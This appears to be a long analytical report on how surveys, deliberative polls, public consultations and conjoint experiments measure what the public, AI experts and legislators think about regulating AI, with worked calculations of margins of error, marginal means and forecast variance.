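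The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) once used a stricter safeguard in a poll on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on large AI models. AIPI's director wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI and so had a strong reason to object to slanted wording. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

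The Maryland respondents came from opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9%. That rate isn't comparable with the similar one for AP-NORC's poll, because the Maryland rate presumably covers only people who had already signed up for surveys.

The Maryland team also removed people who read too fast or made absurd claims, such as having won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. These checks improve the data, but they leave a sample of people willing to read carefully about AI policy for 20 minutes.

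### With and without the briefing

The program had asked about the same proposals in early 2024, also with a briefing. In February 2026 it put shorter versions to a new sample without a briefing. That sample was 2,509 adults, again from opt-in panels (Program for Public Consultation, *National Common Ground Surveys*, 2026). The table shows the share in favor each time, with the 2026 results taken from a summary by the program.

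| Proposal | Briefed, early 2024 | Briefed, August 2025 | Not briefed, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test important AI programs before use | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit those already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained their AI | 72% | 74% | not listed |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
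| Treaty against weapons that fire without human approval | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs | 77% | not asked | 77% |
| New federal agency for AI | 74% | not asked | 80% |

The 2025 survey had a margin of error of 3.0 points. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin, only changes of more than about four points between the two surveys are unlikely to be due to chance. The seven-point fall in support for the weapons treaty is the only change clearly above that threshold.

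Overall support for testing was stable between the two briefed surveys, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Republican support rose from 76% to 84%, while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%. The party subgroups are smaller than the full samples, so chance could explain some of the change, but Republicans may really have become more supportive than Democrats after the presidency changed hands.

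Briefed and unbriefed respondents gave similar answers, which is some evidence against the idea that support for AI rules disappears once people hear the opposing arguments. However, the surveys were months or years apart, and AI was constantly in the news during that time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the briefing.

The wording also changed. The 2024 question paired the treaty on large-scale AI with an international agency that would inspect countries' projects, but the 2026 question didn't mention inspections. If inspections reduced support and the briefing increased it, the two effects could have canceled out. The program could measure the briefing's effect by giving it to a random half of its respondents and asking everyone the same questions in the same week.

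None of these proposals concerned chip exports, chip tracking or data centers. Opinions on how to test software that decides on loans may hold up well against counterarguments because people can easily imagine a computer refusing them a loan. Few voters have experience with chipmaking equipment, so a briefing could change their views on the chip bills much more than their views on loan software.

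### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls let people ask questions and hear how a rule would affect someone else, which they can't do by reading alone. Organizers usually invite people at random and then pick a group that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Participants get balanced information, question experts and talk in small groups.

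Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls differ mainly in how they end. Members of a citizens' assembly typically meet over several days or weekends, then write recommendations and vote on them. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree. They each fill in a questionnaire before and after deliberating, and the researchers measure how opinions have changed.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll from October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers programs that make decisions about people. The topics included work, health care, housing, and the legal duties of the companies that develop or use the programs. The lab compared 202 participants from across the US with a control group of 273 people, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

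A control group is necessary because opinions can change for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news that month. The usual calculation is

effect of deliberation = (after − before, for participants) − (after − before, for the control group)

Suppose that support for a rule rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 61% to 65% in the control group. The effect of taking part is 12 points minus 4, or 8 points.

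With groups of this size, an effect of eight points might be indistinguishable from chance. If the lab compared only final answers, the margin of error for the difference would be about nine points with 202 participants and 273 controls, and about 18 points for the Colorado groups. Asking the same people twice usually makes the comparison more precise, because it cancels out most lasting differences between the groups. Even so, a deliberative poll with 52 people can detect only large changes in opinion.

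The calculation also doesn't show what changed people's minds, because participants got both information and conversation. In *California Considers*, an earlier deliberative poll on the state's future, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used two control groups and showed a video briefing to only one. Suppose support rose by one point in the group without the video, five points in the group with it and 12 points among the participants. The video would account for four points, and the discussions and expert sessions for the other seven. The same design would work well for AI rules, since it would show whether a cheap briefed survey produces most of the change in opinion that an expensive deliberation does.

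Companies fund some of the public deliberation on AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports on forums held in collaboration with Meta, in which 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed wearable AI devices. In November 2025, Stanford also ran an industry-wide forum in which 503 people from the two countries discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. A company can learn a lot about which controls its customers want from such a forum, but a forum on how to deploy agents isn't designed to find out whether the public would prefer a law that bans some agents.

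The agents forum took place on an AI-assisted online platform. People who distrust AI may be less willing to join such a forum, and they are also the most likely to want strict rules. Weighting by age and education wouldn't fully correct for their absence.

After a weekend with experts, participants in a citizen deliberation know much more about AI policy than their neighbors do. Their final answers are therefore evidence of what the public might think if everyone had the same opportunity, not of what it thinks now, and they aren't meant to predict votes. They are more helpful to a legislator who has time to explain a law to voters than to one who faces an election in three weeks.

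### Consultations that anyone can answer

Governments more often hold open consultations, in which they publish a document and invite anyone to comment. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations on AI.

| Country | Open for comment | Subject | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | Responsible AI | 510 |
| Colombia | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | 73 |
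| United States | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | Openly available AI models | 326 |

Aaronson and Moreno criticize all three governments because far less than 1% of the population took part in their consultations. Self-selection is a bigger problem than the low number, since a good national poll also reaches far less than 1%. People who respond to a consultation choose to take part, usually because they already follow the issue or have something to gain or lose.

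The mix of respondents differed greatly between the countries. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments and 36% of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, academics sent 58% of the responses, and only one response was classed as coming from an individual. The American consultation included nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people without a professional interest would work through. Many commenters skipped most of the questions.

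Current events can also affect who takes part. During the Australian consultation, an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government program that had unlawfully used algorithms to claim money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think this may have made people more willing to take part.

Their main complaint is that governments don't listen. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told them its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and included relevant ones, but the document doesn't show which. The US agency didn't explain how the comments had influenced its report either.

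Australia did more. It published a response that connected concerns to planned measures, and it set up a temporary expert group after submissions called for specialized oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still rate it no higher than the other two, which seems harsh. A consultation can be worthwhile if a single submission points out a flaw in a draft. By that standard, it matters more that officials answer the good points than that they adopt the most common ones.

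A large number of responses does not ensure that a consultation is unbiased. Canada's government received responses from more than 11,000 people in a 30-day consultation in October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada Insights from National AI Strategy Consultation* (2026). The themes included risk-based regulation and AI infrastructure under Canadian control. But Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* describes how a group of critics found the online survey biased towards particular outcomes and announced a boycott.

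They then set up their own People's Consultation on AI. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) objects that the official task force leaned heavily towards industry and that 30 days was too short for the people AI affects most. The boycott probably kept many strong supporters of regulation out of the official count, and the rival consultation probably attracted mostly such people. Averaging the two results wouldn't correct for this, because nobody knows how many Canadians each group speaks for.

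### Choosing between packages of rules

Respondents in the briefed survey judged each proposal separately, so even well-informed people could support all of them. A conjoint experiment makes respondents choose between policy packages whose features vary at random.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each package had three features with two versions each:

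- the purpose of the rules, which was either to protect people's safety against harm from AI or to strengthen innovation in AI
- who develops the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- where the rules apply, either nationally or internationally

Respondents saw nine pairs of packages, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. For every pair, they chose the package they preferred and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

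One pair might set rules meant to promote safety, written by technology firms, against rules meant to promote innovation, written by the government. Someone who wants safety and trusts the government has to decide which matters more. A single choice doesn't reveal the reason for it, but many choices between randomly varied packages do. The safety rules come from the government about as often as from firms, and so do the innovation rules. If people choose the safety packages more often, the purpose must be the reason.

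### From a 12-point gap to a head-to-head result

The main statistic is the marginal mean. For the choices, it is

marginal mean of a feature = times people chose a package with the feature / times they saw a package with it

A marginal mean of 50% indicates that a feature makes no difference on average. Lundgren and Tallberg found a gap of 12 percentage points between safety and innovation. The two appeared equally often, and respondents chose exactly one package from each pair, so their marginal means average 50%. People therefore chose packages with safety about 56% of the time and packages with innovation about 44% of the time.

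These figures understate how often safety won when it was actually at stake, because in many pairs both packages had the same purpose. There are eight possible packages (2³), and the survey never paired a package with an identical one. Of the seven possible partners for any package, three have the same purpose and four have the other one. When both packages are for safety, one of them wins and the other loses, which pulls the marginal mean towards 50%. If x is the share of direct contests that safety wins, then

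0.56 = (3/7 × 0.50) + (4/7 × x)

which gives x ≈ 0.605. Safety therefore beat innovation in about 60% of direct contests.

The other two preferences, for government over firms and for international over national rules, were much weaker. Each gap was about a quarter as large, at roughly three points. This is a split of about 51.5% to 48.5%, or 53% to 47% in direct contests. With more than 14,000 respondents, even a gap this small is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that a country's citizens demand international rules.

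A win rate of 60% also doesn't mean that 60% of people prefer safety. If 21% of respondents always chose safety and everyone else ignored the purpose, safety would win

0.21 + (0.79 × 0.50) ≈ 0.605

of the direct contests. The result would be the same if every respondent leaned slightly towards safety. A politician would treat these two electorates very differently. Each respondent saw about five pairs in which the purposes differed, so the researchers could get some idea of which is closer to the truth by counting how many people chose safety every time.

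Even the less popular versions had average ratings above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret this as broad support for regulating AI. It may also reflect the wording, since none of the packages had an obvious drawback and rules that strengthen innovation sound good even to people who would rather have safety.

### Only two countries match the average

The results differ by country, and the overall average hides most of this.

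| Country | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
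| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg report three preferences for the pooled sample and describe preferences as broadly similar across the countries. That description is fair for safety but overstates the similarity for the other two features, and only Germany and the UK have all three preferences.

The result for China is borderline even on safety. The estimate suggests that respondents favour safety, but its p-value is 0.072, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. If people had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The result therefore does not show that Chinese respondents don't care about safety.

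China and the US, the two countries whose respondents didn't prefer international rules, matter most for a treaty because they lead in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries see less need to share control. They explain the Brazilian result by citing research that found people are more open to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

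Preferences also varied somewhat with the area being regulated. Respondents preferred government to firms for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, while the preference for safety was about the same in all three areas.

People who considered AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg also expected people on the left to favor government rules more than people on the right, but found no such difference. If that finding holds up, parties have not yet shaped their voters' views on AI rules, and those views could change once they do.

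Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the current US approach, which emphasizes innovation and leadership by the market, doesn't match what Americans want. Their American respondents preferred safety and government rules. But people can prefer safety as a goal and still oppose most specific safety rules, and the experiment didn't include any such rules.

### What a package would need for compute and costs

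The packages contained no rule on compute, so respondents did not have to choose between a ban on chip exports and a tracking duty, or between training-compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The trade-off between safety and innovation was also abstract, with no specific consequences such as a higher electricity bill or the loss of a local construction project. Lundgren and Tallberg kept the design to three features so that people could follow it, and they name this simplicity as a limitation.

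Choice experiments on chip controls or compute thresholds are hard to find, though the method would suit them. An experiment on data centers could vary the size at which they need a permit, who grants it, how much tax revenue the town receives, and how much the monthly electricity bill changes. Respondents could answer without knowing anything about chips.

Including a price would also show how much people say they would give up for a rule. Suppose that an independent environmental review raises the chance that people choose a package by 10 points, and every extra $5 on the monthly bill lowers it by four. If the effect of the price is steady, the review is worth about $12.50 a month to the average respondent:

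10 / 4 × $5 = $12.50

People who don't have to pay may overstate this amount. A researcher could check this by running the experiment in towns that are about to vote on a data center, with the real tax revenue and electricity bill forecast among the features.

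## Comparing what experts, officials and the public say

Someone drafting an AI law may want to know whether experts agree with voters, or whether legislators disagree with both. Most surveys can't show this because they ask only one group. For a fair comparison, researchers have to ask each group the same question at about the same time, and ask for the same kind of judgment, so that one group's forecasts aren't compared with another's preferences. Readers also need to know where the samples came from, because an apparent gap between experts and the public may only be a gap between people who speak at conferences and people who sign up for web panels.

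### A comparison that doesn't work

When Brandt and Segal presented CFR's results, they cited a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. They called CFR's experts "similarly concerned" because only 5% believed domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

The 74% figure is a judgment of what the government is doing now, while the 5% figure is probably a forecast for 2035, like the main questions in CFR's survey. Brandt and Segal's wording leaves some doubt, because they write in one article that the 5% expect institutions to keep up and in the other that institutions "were keeping pace".

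The questions are too different to compare. An expert might expect courts, schools and agencies to lag behind AI whatever they do, and still oppose more regulation today. The CFR respondents' main concerns included powerful AI companies capturing regulators, and people who fear this may be wary of rules that those companies help to write. A voter might want more regulation now but trust the government to catch up by 2035. Both groups seem dissatisfied, but the two figures don't show which is more so.

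The public's figure also varies between surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 65% of them said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. That is nine points from the result of the other survey of the public, taken at about the same time, so a gap of that size between experts and the public means little when the two groups answered different questionnaires. CFR could have avoided this problem by including the public's question in its own survey.

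### AI experts and the public on the same questions

Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults from Pew's probability panel with those of 1,013 experts. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The adults answered in August 2024 and the experts between August and October.

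| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

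Experts and the public differ widely on what AI will do but have similar views on whether the government will regulate it enough. Many experts evidently expect AI to be good for the country and still worry about weak rules. But the two groups may have different rules in mind. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. Concern about people getting inaccurate information from AI was similar, at 66% of the public and 70% of experts. Both groups might support a law about accuracy but disagree about one to protect jobs.

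Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, so the gaps might come from the make-up of the sample. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. Gender explains only a small part of the gap with the public, because with equal numbers of men and women the expert figure would still have been about 50%, almost three times the public's 17%.

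The 55% in the last row depends on the mix of academics and company employees surveyed, because the two groups disagreed about companies. They had similar views of the government, so the 53% depends less on that mix.

In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center asked almost the same question again in February 2026, in a survey of 5,119 adults. By then the pattern had reversed, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The likely reason is that "the U.S. government" had come to mean the Trump administration.

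Pew doesn't appear to have repeated the expert half of the study. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the new survey, still used the experts' answers from 2024 and fairly compared them with the public's answers from the same year. Comparing the experts' confidence in 2024 with the public's confidence in 2026 would be misleading, because the experts may also have changed their minds when the administration changed.

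### Who expects AI to cause serious harm

Forecasts can be easier to compare than opinions because a resolution criterion defines the event everyone is forecasting. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. All three groups answered within about three weeks.

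This is compatible with Pew's results, in which the public was far more worried than the experts, because people can be very worried about their jobs without ever having thought about AI in the power grid. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. The conditions for the event are also easier to meet than they sound, because either the deaths or the damage would be enough and the forecast covers more than 24 years. Experienced forecasters are probably quicker than the public to notice this.

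Assuming that the event does happen, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall probability for that date:

0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

The superforecasters therefore think such an event is about as likely by 2035 as the public thinks it is by 2050.

LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so it is not a typical cross-section of Americans. The result is also about a reason for regulating AI, not about regulation itself. The institute's summary gives forecasts from experts and superforecasters on whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI system, but none from the public.

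### Similar forecasts, different policies

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to make forecasts about the US economy and to say whether the US should adopt each of six policies. Every group's median forecast for economic growth up to 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5% a year. But 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists.

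The difference in forecasts is much too small to explain the difference in support. More likely, the groups disagree about what a job guarantee would cost, how well the government would run it, or how much it matters that everyone has work. Publishing the economists' forecasts probably wouldn't win over the public, because the public already roughly shares them.

The economists also estimated the probability that the US would adopt each policy by the end of 2026. Their median estimate was below 1% for the job guarantee and highest, at 15%, for a large federal program to speed up AI research. Another policy, which concerned compute, would tax heavy AI users $50 per megawatt-hour of electricity above a threshold and pay the money out to consumers.

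The study's survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, compared with 29% of the public and 70% of the superforecasters. Only 35% of the economists were based in North America, although the policies were for the US. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists by region and experience to match those they had invited, which changed the results little. However, weighting can't establish whether economists willing to spend a day on a survey about AI hold the same views as other economists.

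### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide range of forecasts can mean that experts disagree with each other, or that each of them is unsure. Researchers can separate the two if every expert gives a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single best guess. The method uses the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average of the personal variances + variance of the personal means

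Suppose two experts forecast how many US states will have a moratorium on data centers in 2028. One thinks 4 and 8 are equally likely, and the other thinks the same of 8 and 12. Their means are 6 and 10. Each expert's two numbers are 2 away from that expert's mean, so each forecast has a variance of 2², or 4. The two means are 2 away from the joint mean of 8, so the variance of the means is also 4. The total variance is 8, half from each expert's own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

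Now suppose one expert says 2 or 10 and the other says 6 or 14. The means are still 6 and 10, but each expert's personal variance has risen to 16. The total variance is 20, and the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 80% of it. A survey that asked only for best guesses would have recorded 6 and 10 in both cases.

If experts disagree widely, one of them may know something that the others don't, and bringing them together in a Delphi panel could help. If they are very uncertain, more discussion among the same people may not help much, and it would be wiser for an official to write a law that works whether there are 2 moratoriums or 14.

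Karger and colleagues applied this method to economists' forecasts. They asked each person for a middle estimate, a low estimate with a 10% chance of the outcome falling below it, and a high estimate with a 10% chance of the outcome falling above it. They then fitted a curve to the answers. The table shows the sums of the components they published.

| Economists' forecast | Uncertainty within each person | Disagreement between people |
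|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of adults in the labor force, 2030 | 88% | 12% |
| Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 | 60% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2030 | 86% | 14% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 81% | 19% |

In most cases, about 80% or more of the variance came from the economists' own uncertainty. They disagreed most about how many adults will have or want a job in 2050.

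The researchers also checked whether the economists disagreed about AI or about its effects. For growth in 2030, disagreement about how fast AI will progress made up only 0.3% of the total variance, while disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given rate of AI progress made up 16.1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who imagine "rapid" progress may be picturing different AI systems, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They think this effect is small, because the written explanations showed a broadly similar understanding of the scenarios.

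*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), whose questions are mostly about AI itself, reports a different balance, with uncertainty and disagreement each making up roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts. This may be because economists have decades of data on growth, which Karger and colleagues displayed next to the questions, so their best guesses stay close together. Neither AI nor AI regulation has such a record. Forecasts of new AI rules might therefore show more disagreement than forecasts of growth, but neither study has measured this.

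The method is less informative for yes-or-no events, such as whether Congress will pass a chip bill. Someone who gives the event a probability p has a personal variance of p(1 − p). If half the experts say 20% and half say 80%, the result is

0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25

Uncertainty accounts for 64% of the total, although the experts disagree almost as much as they could in practice. Publishing the individual forecasts is more useful for such questions.

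### Well-off professionals are not officials

Lundgren and Tallberg compared elites with other respondents in their choice experiment in seven countries. They defined elites as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Elites had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other respondents, and a stronger preference for government rules over rules made by technology firms. The two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the rules should be national or international.

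This comparison meets most of the conditions because everyone faced the same choices in the same month. However, it was exploratory (the researchers had not predicted the result), so it needs repeating. The elites also came from the same online panels as everyone else, so they probably included few people who run ministries or large companies, who rarely answer surveys for small rewards.

Lundgren and Tallberg say the pattern is consistent with Pew's study. Pew's experts were indeed more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but the match is weaker on regulation, where the two groups gave similar answers. The studies also compare the public with different groups. A high-earning lawyer who has never studied AI would count as elite in Lundgren and Tallberg's study but not as an expert in Pew's, while a badly paid doctoral student who presented at an AI conference could count as an expert but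 not as elite.

### How little is known about officials

There is little evidence on the views of people who write and enforce the rules. The European Delphi panel had five officials in each round. Brandt and Segal report that 12% of the CFR respondents who described themselves (about 28 people) worked for a national government and 4% for an international organization, but they don't publish these people's answers separately. Pew had too few experts in government to report on them.

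State legislators are easier to find because their names and addresses are public, but few answer. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, or about 2%. They reused many questions from an earlier study of experts and the public so that others could compare the results. Of the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% supported careful management of AI.

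These answers predate ChatGPT, and the sample overrepresented Republicans, which affects the results on which the parties disagreed. 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation over looser oversight. Counting only these two parties, 48% of the sample favored formal regulation, and weighting the answers to match the parties' actual balance in state legislatures would raise that to 51%. With so few respondents, chance could easily produce a larger difference, so the results don't establish a majority either way.

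Legislators also vote on bills, so their survey answers can be checked against their votes. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans (76% and 70%) told Jacobson and colleagues that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But in 2021, Colorado's legislature split along party lines over a bill on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. They kept the requirement to make its workings public, and the bill passed unanimously. Agreement that AI is risky therefore didn't ensure agreement on what to do about it. Votes are imperfect evidence too, since legislators may be following their party or trading favors.

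More recent polls are smaller or harder to assess. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous March poll answered by 40 state legislators. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% wanted state regulation and 8% wanted none. These percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 7% one person and the 40% ten people.

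The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the aides surveyed favored a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, but it doesn't give the number of respondents. Axios lists no such combination among the Ohio answers, so the result doesn't show that aides in Washington disagree with legislators in Ohio. The word "reasonable" probably also attracted some support.

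The best comparison comes from *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, which reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often thought technology complements workers, and favored long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to think it replaces workers, and preferred protection against short-term harm. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups, so they aren't fully explained by, say, politicians' age or education.

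In one study, local politicians were more skeptical of technology's economic benefits where earlier automation had affected many jobs. This suggests that they respond to what they see around them, and that their views of AI may change as its effects become more visible. But the study is about local politicians and economic policy, so it can't show what national officials think about chip exports or training-compute thresholds.

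### What officials think the public wants

Elected officials who want to follow public opinion may misjudge it. Studies of what officials think the public wants from AI rules are hard to find, but research on another subject shows how to do one. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) describes an experiment with 534 state legislators, who overestimated how hostile the other party's voters were and how much those voters supported undemocratic practices. Giving the legislators accurate figures reduced their own support for such practices.

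A similar study on AI could ask legislators what share of their constituents support the Chip Security Act, and ask a sample of those constituents whether they support it. Suppose the legislators guess 45% on average and the true figure is 60%, the level of support in the AI Policy Institute's national poll. Some legislators may then be opposing the bill because they think their voters do. The researchers could give the correct figure to a random half of the legislators and see whether that half becomes more willing to vote for the bill.

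## How far answers depend on wording and sampling

A gap between experts and voters, or between this year's poll and last year's, matters only if it is larger than the differences that wording and sampling alone can produce. Researchers can check this by asking the same people again, giving two wordings to random halves of a sample, comparing independent polls, and finding out who didn't answer. Most of these checks test reliability, meaning whether repeating a measurement gives similar results. A reliable question can still be invalid if it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

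### Asking the same people again

LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact on society by 2040 after nine months, and the averages for experts and superforecasters rose by less than half a level, but individual answers were less steady. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of those who took part both times stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Staying within one level is a loose standard because the scale has only six.

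Many of these changes canceled out in the average. Nobody can say how much of the change was noise, because AI improved a lot in those nine months and people had good reasons to change their minds. Asking again after two weeks would leave less time for real changes of opinion, but some people would remember their first answer and repeat it.

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest measure of reliability is the share of people who give the same answer twice. This share can look better than it is when opinion is as lopsided as it is on AI rules. Suppose 80% support a rule both times, but everyone answers at random with those odds. The share giving the same answer twice would be

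0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If the actual share is 75%, the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is

(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

That is low. The headline figure would be 80% in both polls, although many of the people behind it had no settled view.

### Two wordings for two random halves

In a split-sample experiment, chance decides which respondents see which version of a question. The two halves are alike apart from luck, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. The margin of error for the difference is

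1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who agree in each half, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. Suppose 60% of one half support a limit on chip exports, and 52% of the other half support it after reading that American companies would lose sales. With 500 people in each half, the margin is about six points, so the eight-point drop is probably real. A pollster with 1,000 respondents can't reliably detect effects much smaller than that.

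Where no experiment has tested the wording, the next best option is to compare polls from different organizations. This evidence is weaker because the polls also differ in their samples, dates and methods.

### Guardrails, an agency or the free market

Three American polls on AI rules came out between September 22 and October 2, 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports a survey of 1,074 likely voters, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of voters by the Harris Poll and HarrisX for a Harvard research center.

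| Pollster | What respondents judged | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How important it is that the US "establish guardrails for AI systems" | 91% |
| Quinnipiac | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% |
| Harvard-Harris | Regulation by "a bipartisan government agency" | 74% |
| Rasmussen | Whether government "needs to regulate" AI or should "let the free market decide" | 64% |

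Support varies by 27 points, far more than sampling error could produce. The samples weren't identical, but the wording probably explains most of the range. Quinnipiac's respondents could call guardrails important without giving anything up, and only 7% called them unimportant. Rasmussen offered its respondents a respectable alternative, and 26% chose it.

The agency in the Harvard-Harris question is bipartisan, a condition many people would like whatever the agency did. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, and the word "bipartisan" may reassure some of them. It may also put off people who want regulation but expect a bipartisan agency to deadlock.

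Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions slower AI development as a drawback, but many respondents see it as a benefit. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Wording such as "even if it raises prices" or "even if China gets ahead" would better test how much people would give up for safety standards.

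All four results show a majority for some kind of rule, and this finding is more trustworthy because it holds across different wordings. Support for AI regulation depends on which regulation is proposed and what people would have to give up for it, so none of these percentages measures support for AI regulation in general.

Changes over time are easier to interpret when a pollster keeps the same wording. Rasmussen Reports found 61% in favor of regulation in March and 64% in September, with a margin of error of three points for the September survey. If the March margin was the same, the margin for the change is about 4.2 points, so the three-point rise could be due to chance. The reported margin matches that of a simple random sample of 1,074 people, so it probably leaves out the design effect of weighting.

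### An earlier test of the same problem

The best-known early polls on restricting AI came in spring 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research. The polling company YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favor of a pause. One version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, repeated the question that April but mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. It also repeated questions that Monmouth University had asked Americans in January.

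| Question | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause on certain AI research | 58–61% (YouGov) | 51% |
| Want a federal agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs | 55% (Monmouth) | 70% |
| Expect AI to do more good than harm | 9% (Monmouth) | 48% |

Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support for a pause in its survey. That is plausible, but one of YouGov's three versions also included a short opposing statement, and 60% still supported the pause. The answer options or the people on the panel may matter just as much as the wording.

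Wording doesn't explain every gap between polls. On the agency question, Rethink Priorities used nearly the same wording as Monmouth and got a result 15 points higher. It surveyed people on Prolific, an opt-in panel, and adjusted the results to match the US population. Monmouth had polled a few months earlier and had only 805 respondents, but the sampling error for a poll of that size is too small to explain a 15-point gap.

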